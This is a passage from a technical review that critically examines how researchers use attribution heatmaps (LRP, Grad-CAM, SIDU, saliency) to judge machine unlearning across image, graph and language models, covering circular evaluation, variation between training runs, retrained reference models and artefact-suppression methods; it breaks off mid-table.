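The comparison with CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. Both experiments used a ResNet-50 and images of the same size, but the CIFAR-10 network had to lose about 25% of the layer, compared with 10% in the other experiment, and its maps changed more.

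The other two datasets don't fit this explanation. The mini-ImageNet network has even more classes and also lost about 10% of its layer, yet its maps changed markedly. The CIFAR-100 edit cut about 200 neurons, while cutting about 80 on MNIST produced an easily visible change, so the absolute number of neurons cut can't explain the results across all four datasets either. That number might still matter within a single network design, since MNIST and mini-ImageNet used other designs.

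A different explanation is that the network kept most of its evidence for the class. A classifier gets an image wrong as soon as one other class scores higher. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and its closest rival has 8. Removing neurons that contribute 3 lowers the correct class to 7, so the image counts as forgotten even though 70% of the original score remains. If the remaining neurons respond to the same object, the new map has the same shape as the old one and is 30% weaker. Scaling each map to its own maximum would hide even that difference. With 99 rivals instead of nine, one is also more likely to score close to the correct class, so removing less would be enough.

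If this explanation is right, the CIFAR-100 maps correctly show that the network still has most of its evidence for the class, even though the accuracy of 0.01 makes the forgetting look complete. Chang and colleagues instead trust the accuracy and look for a reason why the maps didn't match it. Comparing the logits before and after the edit would show which view is right. So would drawing maps of the same network as the cut grows, since Chang and colleagues already measured its accuracy after cuts of 7.5%, 10% and 12.5%.

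### Using the same method to edit and to judge

Some of the change in the maps was bound to happen, because Chang and colleagues cut the neurons to which LRP had given the most relevance and then measured relevance again. Take a layer that feeds the output directly, and let S be the set of neurons they cut. With the basic rule and the logit as the starting score, each neuron's relevance is its contribution to the logit, x_j w_jc. The edit doesn't touch the neurons outside S, so their relevance stays the same. If the cut neurons then output zero, the total relevance in the layer falls by exactly

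Σ_{j in S} x_j w_jc.

The method selected the neurons in S because their relevance to the forgotten class was large, so relevance would fall after the edit whether those neurons were the network's only means of recognising the class or one of several. It would also fall if LRP was wrong about what the earlier layers detect, because the second map would repeat the error. The new map therefore confirms that the edit was carried out, but it isn't independent evidence that the class is gone.

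The circularity doesn't affect the accuracy results. Cutting the neurons is an intervention on the network, so the failed prediction shows that they mattered for the class. This is a stronger test of LRP than the maps that follow it.

The maps would be more informative with further comparisons. Cutting the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much a map changes after any edit of that size. Judging the result by covering parts of the image would avoid using LRP both to choose the neurons and to check the edit. Most importantly, a retrained network's map would show what forgetting should look like. Chang and colleagues did retrain a network for every dataset, but they used it only for the accuracy tables. Their figures show maps only for the original and edited networks, so readers cannot tell whether retraining would also have produced more blue pixels, or hardly any change.

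The same problem can arise with other attribution methods. *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024) used Grad-CAM heatmaps to check a classifier that had forgotten one person's face. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a convolutional layer by how strongly the class score responds to them, adds the weighted channels up and keeps the positive part. Before unlearning, the maps highlighted the face. Afterwards the highlighting weakened or disappeared there and shifted towards the background, while the maps for other people stayed the same. But the unlearning method works by making the class's logit less sensitive to the forgotten images, and Grad-CAM builds its map from the sensitivity of that logit. The training objective concerns sensitivity to the input and Grad-CAM concerns sensitivity to an internal layer, but the two are close enough that a weaker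 map is expected even if the network can still recognise the face by other means.

### Heatmaps that disperse

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPErase*, made CLIP forget the connection between pictures of apples and the word "apple". CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption end up close together in a shared space. It classifies an image by finding the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's. Their method simultaneously trains the model to reduce the similarity between images and texts in the forget set, keep matching pairs together in the retain set, and stay close to the original model's outputs on the retain set. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the forget set fell from 86.08% to 0.00%.

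Yang and colleagues' heatmaps for apple pictures were concentrated on the fruit before unlearning. Afterwards, the heatmaps looked random and spread over the whole image. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model no longer aligns the picture with the word.

The paper calls the pictures "attention heatmaps" but doesn't name the method that produced them, and the meaning of the result depends on that method. If the heatmaps show attention weights inside the image encoder, they don't involve the word "apple". If they show how similar each part of the picture is to the word, then training directly reduced almost the same quantity. In that case, the dispersal could even come from the colour scale, because stretching similarities that are all close to zero over the full range of colours turns small random differences into a scattered pattern.

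The heatmaps also do not show whether the change was specific to apples, because they cover only pictures from the forget set. Accuracy on the retained classes rose from 72.85% to 90.99%, so the procedure also taught CLIP a good deal about CIFAR-100, and that extra training could have changed the heatmaps for every class. The same comparison for retained classes would have shown whether the dispersal was limited to apples.

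Other results give better evidence of forgetting. When Yang and colleagues used the edited text encoder in an image generator, an object detector found apples in 2% of the pictures generated from captions mentioning apples, down from 100% before the edit. This shows directly that the word had lost most of its effect, at least in the text encoder.

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds the comparison that Chang and colleagues left out, using Grad-CAM to compare an original, an unlearned and a retrained model on three images. The unlearned and retrained models both predicted "cat" for a picture of a bird, which suggests that the mistake is one retraining would also produce. The unlearned model's map was more diffuse, which the paper interprets as a loss of features specific to birds. For a ship in the forget set, the map became sparser and more localised, which the paper interprets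 as reduced reliance on the original features. For a similar ship in the retain set, the paper interprets a more diffuse map as a sign that features were partly preserved.

Both spreading out and contracting can count as signs of forgetting in a map, but spreading out can also count as a sign of retention. Chang and colleagues similarly accept both a marked change and almost no change. Without a prediction made in advance, nearly any pair of maps can be read as evidence that unlearning worked. The retrained model's map could serve as that prediction, but three images are too few to show how closely an unlearned model should match it. A faint map also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has forgotten a class. In one example, the original model classified an image correctly with a confidence of 0.998 although the Grad-CAM map at the chosen layer was faint. The same map from an unlearned model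 would have looked like successful forgetting.

### Language models

No published study appears to compare LRP maps of a language model before and after unlearning. The closest work uses LRP to choose the edit, then evaluates the result with other methods.

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to find the parts of a small language model behind toxic and repetitive text. The model was OPT, with 125 million parameters. They collected 93 prompts that led it to write highly toxic replies and 128 ordinary passages from the web. With the epsilon rule and AttnLRP, they computed the average relevance of each component on both sets and took the difference:

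R_diff = R_general − R_toxic.

They then removed the components with the lowest values. This improves on ranking neurons by the unwanted behaviour alone, as Chang and colleagues do, because relevance to ordinary text counts against removal. But it doesn't fully protect ordinary text. A component with a general relevance of 0.5 and a toxic relevance of 0.9 scores −0.4, so it is removed before one with values of 0 and 0.3, which scores −0.3, even though the second contributes nothing to ordinary text.

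Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers they targeted, lowered the average toxicity of the replies. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly it predicts the next word, did not get worse. To reduce repetition, they used 53 prompts and removed about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, which raised the share of distinct tokens in the replies. In both cases, selecting by LRP worked better than selecting by gradients or by Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input.

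Hatefi and colleagues avoid the circularity in the maps by judging the edit on the text the model generates. But they measured the improvement on the same 93 prompts they had used to choose the components, and even on these the effect varied. A test on new toxic prompts would show whether they had found the source of the behaviour or only what those prompts have in common. Their goal also differs from unlearning as defined by retraining. They didn't specify training data whose influence should disappear, and they had no model trained without toxic text to compare with.

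*Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also computes LRP relevance for a language model's parameters, in this case to guide fine-tuning. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, do work on unlearning, but they use masking instead of LRP. They hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the log-probability of each token in the answer changes:

Δ_i = |log p(token i | question) − log p(token i | question with nouns hidden)|.

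They combine this score with the model's uncertainty about each token and direct the unlearning at the tokens that score highest. In an answer about an author, for example, a birthplace should score higher than the word "the".

Both LRP and this masking score could be used to compare a model before and after unlearning. For a question about the forgotten content, one would fix the original answer and measure how strongly each answer token depends on the names in the question in both models. Fixing the answer keeps the explained output the same even if the unlearned model would now write something else. The comparison would also need a model retrained without the forgotten content, since some dependence on the question is normal. Even a model trained without any text about an author can use the name to predict a likely nationality.

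## Comparisons scored against marked regions and a retrained model

Pujol Vidal and colleagues scored their heatmaps numerically and applied the same measures to a retrained network. They made the heatmaps with SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness), not LRP. SIDU turns the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer into masks, then measures how each mask affects the output and how distinctive it is. It weights the masks by these two measurements and sums them into one heatmap.

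A SIDU heatmap ranks regions by relative importance. It has no negative scores, and its scores do not sum to the network's count, so results from SIDU may not carry over to LRP.

### The harbour experiment

The footage comes from the Long-Term Thermal-Imaging Drift dataset, which has 1,069,428 frames from 188 days between May 2020 and April 2021. Boxes mark the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Most objects are small because the camera is mounted high up and has low resolution.

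Pujol Vidal and colleagues trained the original network for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The retrained network was also trained for ten epochs, but on new labels that leave out people. They also made four edited networks, each trained for three epochs on the new labels. Fine-tune starts from the original weights. Prune first removes the smallest 95% of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers, Reinit replaces those weights with new random values, and Confuse adds Gaussian noise to the convolutional weights.

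Prune, Reinit and Confuse are adapted from strong entries in a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The competition was about classification, but the harbour network returns a single number, so Pujol Vidal and colleagues dropped the parts of these methods that need class probabilities or labels. The results therefore don't show how well the full methods work.

Their main measure is Heatmap Coverage, the average share of a heatmap that falls inside the boxes:

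HC = (1/N) · Σ_j [ sum(H_j ⊙ M_j) / sum(H_j) ].

H_j is the heatmap for image j, and M_j is a mask with the value 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Coverage was computed separately for the boxes around people and the boxes around the objects the network still has to count.

Attention Shift measures how far an edited network's heatmaps have moved from the original network's:

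AS = (1/N) · Σ_j std(H_j^edited − H_j^original),

where std is the standard deviation over all pixels. Despite its name, the measure doesn't involve attention weights.

The table gives their results and adds the ratio of the two coverages. The count error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted count and the label.

| Network | Count error | Coverage of people (×10⁻³) | Coverage of retained objects (×10⁻³) | People / retained | Attention Shift (×10⁻⁵) |
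|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.043 | 3.977 | 3.903 | 1.02 | – |
| Retrained | 0.553 | 1.223 | 3.299 | 0.37 | 2.085 |
| Fine-tune | 0.611 | 2.802 | 6.827 | 0.41 | 1.426 |
| Prune | 0.613 | 2.511 | 6.434 | 0.39 | 1.391 |
| Reinit | 0.569 | 2.214 | 5.464 | 0.41 | 1.486 |
| Confuse | 0.587 | 1.989 | 7.632 | 0.26 | 1.492 |

The original network's error is high, presumably because it still counts people and the new labels do not.

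### Which edit worked best?

All four edits reduced the coverage of people, but less than retraining did. Confuse came closest, with a reduction 72% as large as retraining's, while Fine-tune's was 43% as large. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that purpose-built unlearning methods remove human patterns better than fine-tuning alone, but note that traces of those patterns remain.

Fine-tune's coverage of people is more than twice the retrained network's, but its coverage of retained objects is also about twice as high, so its ratio of 0.41 is close to the retrained network's 0.37. Prune's ratio is the closest to the retrained network's. Confuse has the lowest ratio, but it is so far below the retrained network's that Confuse is the worst method if the aim is to match retraining.

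Coverage of retained objects raises the same issue. Pujol Vidal and colleagues treat higher values as better, which again favours Confuse. They write that edited networks can concentrate their heatmaps on the target objects better than a retrained network can. But retraining lowered this coverage slightly, from 3.903 to 3.299, while the edits raised it by between 40% and 96%. If unlearning should match the result of retraining, the edits moved coverage in the wrong direction. Reinit's coverage is closest to the retrained network's, and Confuse's is furthest from it. Reinit also has the lowest count error of the four.

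Pujol Vidal and colleagues suggest that the edited networks find the retained objects more easily after unlearning people, since bicycles often appear with riders. The edited networks also trained for three epochs after the edit, on top of the ten before it, and this extra training might have made their heatmaps more concentrated even if the labels had stayed the same. Training the original network for three more epochs on its old labels would have tested this.

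### What the scores leave out

Even for Confuse, the two coverages add up to less than 1%, so over 99% of the heatmap lies outside the boxes. The scores therefore measure changes in only a tiny part of each map. Some of the heatmap outside the boxes may have spilled over from nearby objects, since SIDU builds its heatmaps from a coarse layer and the objects are small.

Coverage also depends on the area of the boxes. If the boxes around people took up 200 of an image's 100,000 pixels, a uniform heatmap would have a coverage of 2.0 × 10⁻³, almost exactly Confuse's score. Pujol Vidal and colleagues don't report the areas, so Confuse's heatmaps may place more relevance on people than a uniform heatmap would, less, or the same amount. Dividing coverage by the boxes' share of the image would show which, because a uniform heatmap would always score 1. The ratio of 1.02 for the original network doesn't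 show that people and retained objects matter equally, because a vehicle's box is usually larger than a person's. Comparisons within a column are safer, since every network is scored on the same boxes.

Riders' boxes also overlap with those of their bicycles. Heat in the overlap counts towards both coverages, so even a network that relies only on bicycles will have some coverage of people. The retrained network may also reasonably use the rider, since a person in a cycling posture is evidence of a bicycle. The ideal coverage of people is therefore probably above zero. Scoring the person-only, bicycle-only and shared pixels separately would make the result clearer. Boxes are also less precise than the artefact masks available when experimenters plant the feature themselves.

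Attention Shift measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a heatmap assigns values of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 to a person, a bicycle and two patches of background. Moving 0.3 from the person to the bicycle, or from the bicycle to the person, gives the same standard deviation of the changes, 0.21. Pujol Vidal and colleagues nevertheless treat a larger shift as better. Because retraining produced the largest shift, they infer that the edited networks retain some attention to people.

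That inference doesn't account for the retrained network starting from new random weights, while the edited networks started from the original network's weights. Two networks trained on the original labels from different random weights would also have a positive Attention Shift between them, although neither had forgotten anything. Measuring that shift would show how much of the retrained network's 2.085 × 10⁻⁵ comes from forgetting people.

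The written description of the heatmaps doesn't fully agree with the scores either. Pujol Vidal and colleagues say that the original and retrained networks' heatmaps both show significant attention to regions with people, although the retrained network has the table's lowest score for coverage of people. They caution that researchers disagree on how well such heatmaps identify the important regions. Hiding the people in the images would test more directly whether the networks rely on them.

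### Attribution on graphs

Ahsan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Forget and Explain*, applied a before-and-after check to graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. A removed node can therefore leave traces in its neighbours.

They chose 5% of the nodes at random as the forget set in each of five standard datasets. They compared retraining with three unlearning methods, GNNDelete, GraphEditor and IDEA, using two network designs and three random seeds. For attribution they used plain gradient saliency, not LRP. Node v's score is

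a_v = ‖∇_{x_v} ℓ‖,

where x_v contains the node's features and ℓ is the classification loss. The score measures how sensitive the loss is to the node, and it can't be negative. They also extracted the part of the graph within two links of the forgotten nodes, and trained a small decision tree to imitate the network's predictions.

From these they computed five measures:

- Residual attribution is the forgotten nodes' share of the total attribution after unlearning.
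- Heatmap shift is the average absolute change in attribution over all nodes.
- Explainability score deviation is the same average over the forgotten nodes alone.
- Graph edit distance is the number of links that appear in only one of the two local graphs, before or after unlearning.
- Graph rule shift is the number of decision-tree rules that disappear.

Ahsan and colleagues checked the results against a membership inference attack. They report the attack's performance as an AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The following results are for Cora, a citation dataset, and use the simpler of the two network designs.

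| Method | Forgotten nodes' share, before → after | Heatmap shift | Score deviation | Graph edit distance | Attack AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.77% → 0.00% | 0.016 | 0.014 | 6,975 | 0.520 → 0.525 |
| GNNDelete | 4.74% → 0.00% | 0.015 | 0.014 | 6,975 | 0.520 → 0.515 |
| GraphEditor | 4.70% → 5.32% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 1,113 | 0.520 → 0.521 |
| IDEA | 5.00% → 4.77% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.519 → 0.519 |

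Ahsan and colleagues conclude that retraining and GNNDelete achieve near-complete forgetting, GraphEditor achieves partial forgetting, and IDEA leaves residual signals. The results are much the same on the other datasets.

Most of this pattern comes from whether the nodes are still in the graph. Retraining and GNNDelete remove them, and a removed node can't receive attribution. Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the deletion. The graph edit distance has a similar limitation, because it compares two graphs without using the network's weights. Retraining and GNNDelete have identical average distances on all five datasets because they delete the same nodes.

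The starting share of about 5% is also unsurprising, because a random 5% of the nodes will on average receive 5% of the attribution, whether or not the network has learned anything specific from them. IDEA's final share of 4.77% is therefore weak evidence that it failed. A retrained network might give the same nodes a similar share if someone put them back into the graph, because they would again pass information to their neighbours. Running the retrained weights on the original graph would have separated the effect of unlearning from the effect of deleting the nodes.

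The shares before unlearning also give an accidental estimate of the noise in the results. Each seed used the same forget set for every method, so these shares should be the same in every row if the original networks are the same. On Pubmed, another citation dataset, they range from 4.23% to 4.99% for the simpler design. This difference of 0.76 percentage points is almost as large as the biggest change GraphEditor made in that design, which was 0.80 points.

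Heatmap shift depends on the network, but a larger shift isn't always better. On a dataset of computer science co-authors, GNNDelete shifted the map of the second network design by 0.010, compared with 0.003 for retraining. If more change meant more forgetting, GNNDelete would beat retraining, which is the reference. The decision trees are misleading in the same way. They usually lost about eight rules under GraphEditor, more than under retraining, although Ahsan and colleagues classify GraphEditor as partial forgetting. Ahsan and colleagues treat the number of lost rules as a rough diagnostic because the trees can vary for other reasons.

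The membership inference attack can't resolve these doubts because it could barely detect the training nodes even before unlearning, when its AUC was between 0.501 and 0.559 across all the datasets. Ahsan and colleagues treat the attribution changes as their primary evidence and the attack as a supplementary check. Retraining was one of their four methods, but they didn't measure how closely the other three methods' maps matched the retrained network's.

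### How much maps vary between training runs

Researchers often compare an unlearned model with a single retrained one. *Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for such comparisons, built after two months of weekly discussions with two unlearning experts, and calls the retrained model the "gold standard". In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, the unlearned model's Grad-CAM map for a picture of a car closely resembles the retrained model's, which the paper says suggests that the unlearned model has recovered similar features. Interpreting this resemblance requires knowing how closely two retrained models' maps resemble each other.

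Eitel and Ritter (2019) measured this kind of variation with LRP in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*. They trained the same network ten times to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The networks' balanced accuracy ranged from 83.06% to 90.12%. Eitel and Ritter averaged each network's maps over the correctly identified patients, then compared the ten brain regions with the most relevance.

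| How they ranked the regions | Average overlap, LRP | Average overlap, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Total relevance | 96.8% | 72.6% |
| Relevance divided by region size | 88.4% | 69.0% |
| Relevance in patients relative to healthy people | 78.0% | 46.4% |

LRP was the most consistent of the four methods Eitel and Ritter tested on all three rankings. But the 96.8% overlap partly reflects anatomy, because regions such as the white matter and the cerebellum collect a lot of relevance simply by being large. Agreement fell once they corrected for size, and fell further when they compared patients with healthy people. Like the total-relevance ranking, Heatmap Coverage doesn't correct for size, so it could also appear more stable than the evidence behind it.

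*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) objects that this design cannot establish how robust an attribution method is, because the ten networks may use different evidence, in which case a good method should give different maps. The objection matters less for unlearning, because an auditor needs to know how much retrained models' maps differ, regardless of whether the differences come from the models or the attribution method.

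LRP maps of language models can vary far more. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles. The random seed determined the starting weights of the final classifier, the order of the texts and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. All 200 models were between 93.1% and 96.6% accurate, but their LRP maps had a correlation of only 0.15 for one news text and 0.39 for another, where 1 would mean identical maps. Restricting the comparison to the 50 most accurate models raised the correlations only to 0.18 and 0.47. In one example, two models gave the most relevance to punctuation and conjunctions, while a third gave it to words such as "government" and "European Union".

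Someone who compared the third model with either of the other two could easily conclude that an edit had moved the evidence from style to politics, although no edit had taken place. All the models started from the same pretrained CamemBERT, so retraining the whole model could produce even larger differences.

Variation depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained models on ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". The LRP maps were almost identical across 100 equally accurate models and gave high relevance only to the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" defined the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's map and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. Maps correlate more strongly with a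 mean than with each other, so 0.7 corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two typical models.

In a frame that contains only people, a retrained harbour network should return zero because nothing it counts is present. If this result for sentences also holds for thermal images, retrained networks' maps will differ most on the frames that matter for the check.

Attribution maps from other methods also vary between training runs, though how much depends on the measure. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) used SHAP and integrated gradients, two methods that score features against a baseline. For each pair of networks that differed only in their training randomness, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network a map came from. Their consistency score is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. Deep networks scored between 0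 and 0.34, while a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model, scored 0.94. A low score means only that the maps can be told apart; they may still highlight similar features. The test would probably distinguish an unlearned network from a retrained one even after perfect unlearning, because it can distinguish two networks trained on the same data.

Differences in network design add to the variation. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten versions each of several image models to predict how authentic people find a picture. The Grad-CAM and LIME maps were mostly stable within a design but agreed only weakly across designs, even when the models predicted equally well. They kept the pretrained part of each model fixed and trained only a small final section, so the maps might be less stable under full retraining.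 The retrained reference should at least have the same design as the model under test.

Comparing regions may reduce the noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their attribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations stayed stable across seeds for two network designs, even though the maps themselves varied. Eitel and Ritter's results suggest correcting such rankings for region size.

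### Using several retrained models

The definition of unlearning compares two random procedures, so the reference should be a range of retrained models. Suppose a developer retrains K networks from different seeds. Let d be a distance between two maps, H_u the unlearned network's map and H_k the map of retrained network k. The average distance from the unlearned network to the reference is

D_u = (1/K) · Σ_k d(H_u, H_k),

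and the average distance between retrained networks is

D_r = [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ_{k<l} d(H_k, H_l).

If D_u is about as large as D_r, the unlearned network's maps are about as close to the retrained networks' maps as the retrained networks' maps are to each other. The original network's maps should be clearly farther from the retrained networks' maps, or the measure can't detect the forgotten content. Yong and colleagues follow the same logic when they compare internal representations with those of ten retrained models.

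The number of retrained networks limits how much one can conclude. If unlearning and retraining produced the same distribution of models, an unlearned network compared with K retrained ones would have the highest coverage of people with probability 1/(K + 1). With one retrained network, this would happen half the time by chance. Reducing the probability to 5% takes 19 retrained networks.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues had only one retrained network. All four edited networks had a higher coverage of people than the retrained one, but they came from the same original network, so they don't count as four independent tests. Confuse's excess of 0.766 × 10⁻³ is a clear failure to match retraining if coverage typically varies by 0.1 × 10⁻³ between retrained networks, but could be chance if it typically varies by 0.8 × 10⁻³. The unlearning procedure should also be repeated from several original networks,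 because a single edited network might be unusually good or bad.

Researchers can retrain a small model 19 times to learn which map measures are stable enough to use. Nobody would do this with a commercial model, because the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining.

### When the training order matters

Some unlearning methods cannot guarantee a match with retraining, however they are tuned. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study models that learn from several datasets one after another, as most language models do. They consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. These methods have no access to the order of the earlier training stages, but their results depend on it.

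Their proof concerns linear models with more parameters than they need to fit the data. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with weights that differ by Δθ₀. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent, which changes the weights so as to increase the error on those examples. After t steps, the difference is

Δθ_t = (I + M)^t · Δθ₀, where M = (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ X_U.

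Here I is the identity matrix, X_U contains the inputs to be forgotten and η is the step size. The difference grows exponentially in the directions that the forgotten inputs span and stays the same in all others. If M equals 0.1 in one direction, an initial difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions eventually differ so much that they can't both be close to those of the same retrained model.

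The two models' relevance maps also diverge. In a linear model, LRP's basic rule gives input i a relevance of x_i θ_i, so the models' scores for that input differ by x_i times the difference in their values of θ_i. The same unlearning procedure could therefore produce a map close to the reference for one model and far from it for the other.

Yu and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, varying the position of a safety dataset, and then made the model unlearn that dataset. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log-probability of the safety responses fell by 14.85 when the safety dataset had come first and by 2.92 when it had come last. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% across the orders.

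The argument shows that no single local method can succeed for every training history. A local method might still come close to retraining for a particular model. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, such as the four harbour edits, which train on relabelled frames.

Training in stages also makes the retrained reference model harder to reproduce, because the order of the remaining datasets can change the result. An auditor who has the retained data but not the training history therefore can't be sure of retraining the right model, and averaging over random seeds would not correct for using the wrong order.

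## Experiments where the feature to be forgotten is known

Nobody knows how much relevance a correctly edited harbour network should place on people, so any single relevance map is hard to judge. Artefact unlearning offers a better-controlled test of LRP. An artefact is an input feature, such as a watermark, that a network wrongly relies on because it coincided with a label in training. Experimenters can plant one themselves, so they know where it is in every image and can measure the network's reliance on it by adding it to new images and checking how the predictions change.

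In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They printed a camera-style timestamp on half of the training photographs of the tench, a fish. They also stamped 0.1% of the photographs from all classes and relabelled those as tench. When they stamped every test photograph, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell from 68.7% to 43.5%. Some of this loss of 25 percentage points may come from the stamp covering up detail, but the rest measures the network's reliance on the timestamp without using a relevance map.

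For the maps, they computed artefact relevance, which is the share of absolute relevance inside the artefact's mask:

artefact relevance = Σ_i |R_i M_i| / Σ_j |R_j|.

R_i is the LRP score of pixel i, and M_i is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere. The measure resembles the Heatmap Coverage used for the harbour network and has the same limits. It depends on the size of the marked area, and it falls if relevance outside that area grows.

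### Treating an artefact as a direction

An artefact such as a timestamp slightly changes the activations of many neurons, so removing a single neuron usually doesn't remove its influence. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats an artefact as a direction in a layer's activation space. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.

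Their method, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), finds the direction by comparing images from one class with and without the artefact. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at a chosen layer. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v here. The method then replaces an image's activations a with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z).

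This sets the component along v to the value it has at a reference point z and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For example, if v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2).

The projective variant, P-ClArC, uses the average activation of images without the artefact as z. It inserts the formula into the network as an extra layer and needs no training. The augmentative variant, A-ClArC, uses the average activation of images with the artefact. It adds the artefact to randomly chosen images during fine-tuning, so that the later layers learn that it no longer predicts a class. Anders and colleagues call P-ClArC suppression rather than true unlearning, because the network's weights do not change.

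LRP can show which parts of an image activate such a direction. Here it starts from vᵀa, the component of the activations along v, rather than from a class's logit, and propagates that value back to the pixels.

### What the difference maps showed

Anders and colleagues subtracted each edited network's LRP map from the original network's map of the same image. They did the same for a baseline network fine-tuned for equally long without added artefacts. This control, which the harbour experiment lacked, matters here because fine-tuning alone changed the maps. For a garbage truck with a watermark in the corner, the baseline gained and lost relevance along edges throughout the picture, while A-ClArC consistently removed relevance from the watermark.

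The change in relevance on the watermark came with almost no change in the predictions. Adding the watermark to all test images barely reduced the accuracy of either network, so there was little accuracy to recover. For Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, relevance on the characters fell, and the edited network was also clearly more accurate than the baseline on test images with the characters added.

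In one case, the LRP maps revealed a failure that the accuracy test had missed. Many ImageNet pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute, contain a coloured pattern. The pattern is hard to paste onto other images, so Anders and colleagues simulated it by adding the CAV to the activations. A-ClArC made the network far more accurate on this test, but the maps showed that the full pattern had not lost its relevance. The test used the same direction as the edit, so it could only show that the network had learned to ignore that direction, which probably didn't capture the pattern.

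P-ClArC has the same problem in a stricter form. For any number c,

h(a + cv) = h(a),

because the projection removes whatever someone has added along v. In one test, Anders and colleagues added the direction for mannequin heads, which often appear in pictures of the class "stole", to other images at layer 4. The average normalised logit of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and that of "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. P-ClArC brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. This confirms that the direction matters for "stole", but the recovery is largely built into the formula. Anders and colleagues recognise this and use LRP maps of real images to check what the direction stands for.

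Another artefact of the same class is the rounded corners in some pictures of stoles. Maps of the CAV highlighted these corners at both layer 4 and layer 10. Suppressing the direction at layer 4 reduced the relevance of the corners, as intended. At layer 10, it unexpectedly reduced mainly the relevance of the stole itself, while the relevance of the corners rose.

Anders and colleagues offer two explanations. They had scaled each map by its largest absolute score, so when the stole lost relevance, the corners may have gained it only in relative terms. The artefact was also poorly defined, since every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. A classifier trained on these pictures can't separate the corners from the stole, and the later layer may represent the stole more strongly. Whatever the cause, the map showed that the direction responded to the right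 pixels but did not predict the effect of suppressing that direction.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and relevance on the same networks

Dreyer and colleagues found the same weakness in a more direct test. They added an artefact to images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared the average change with the CAV. In VGG-16, the directions from classifiers and other regression methods had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change (1 is a perfect match). A direction based on the covariance between activations and artefact labels scored above 0.9. Yet LRP maps of both kinds of direction highlighted the artefact about equally well for all three planted artefacts.

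Their own unlearning method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), uses the covariance-based direction. It fine-tunes the network with an additional penalty,

L = (∇_a f(a) · v)²,

where f(a) is the output computed from the activations a. The bracket measures how fast the output changes when the activations move along v, so the penalty is zero only if a small step in the artefact's direction leaves the output unchanged. All layers up to the one that supplies a stay frozen, since otherwise the direction could drift during training.

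They compared it with P-ClArC, A-ClArC and an older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which penalises the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels inside the artefact's mask. The experiments covered four datasets and three architectures, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Besides the timestamp, they tested two planted artefacts that cover the whole image and one that occurs naturally in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Networks that predict blonde hair from these photographs use shirt collars as evidence against it, because many dark-haired men in the data wear suits.

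The table gives the VGG-16 results for the two localised artefacts. The TCAV score is the share of artefact images for which a step along v would raise the output, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. Sensitivity is the average absolute size of that effect, in the paper's units. The uncorrected networks had the same ten epochs of fine-tuning as the others.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, artefact images | TCAV | Sensitivity | Artefact relevance |
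|---|---|---|---|---|---|
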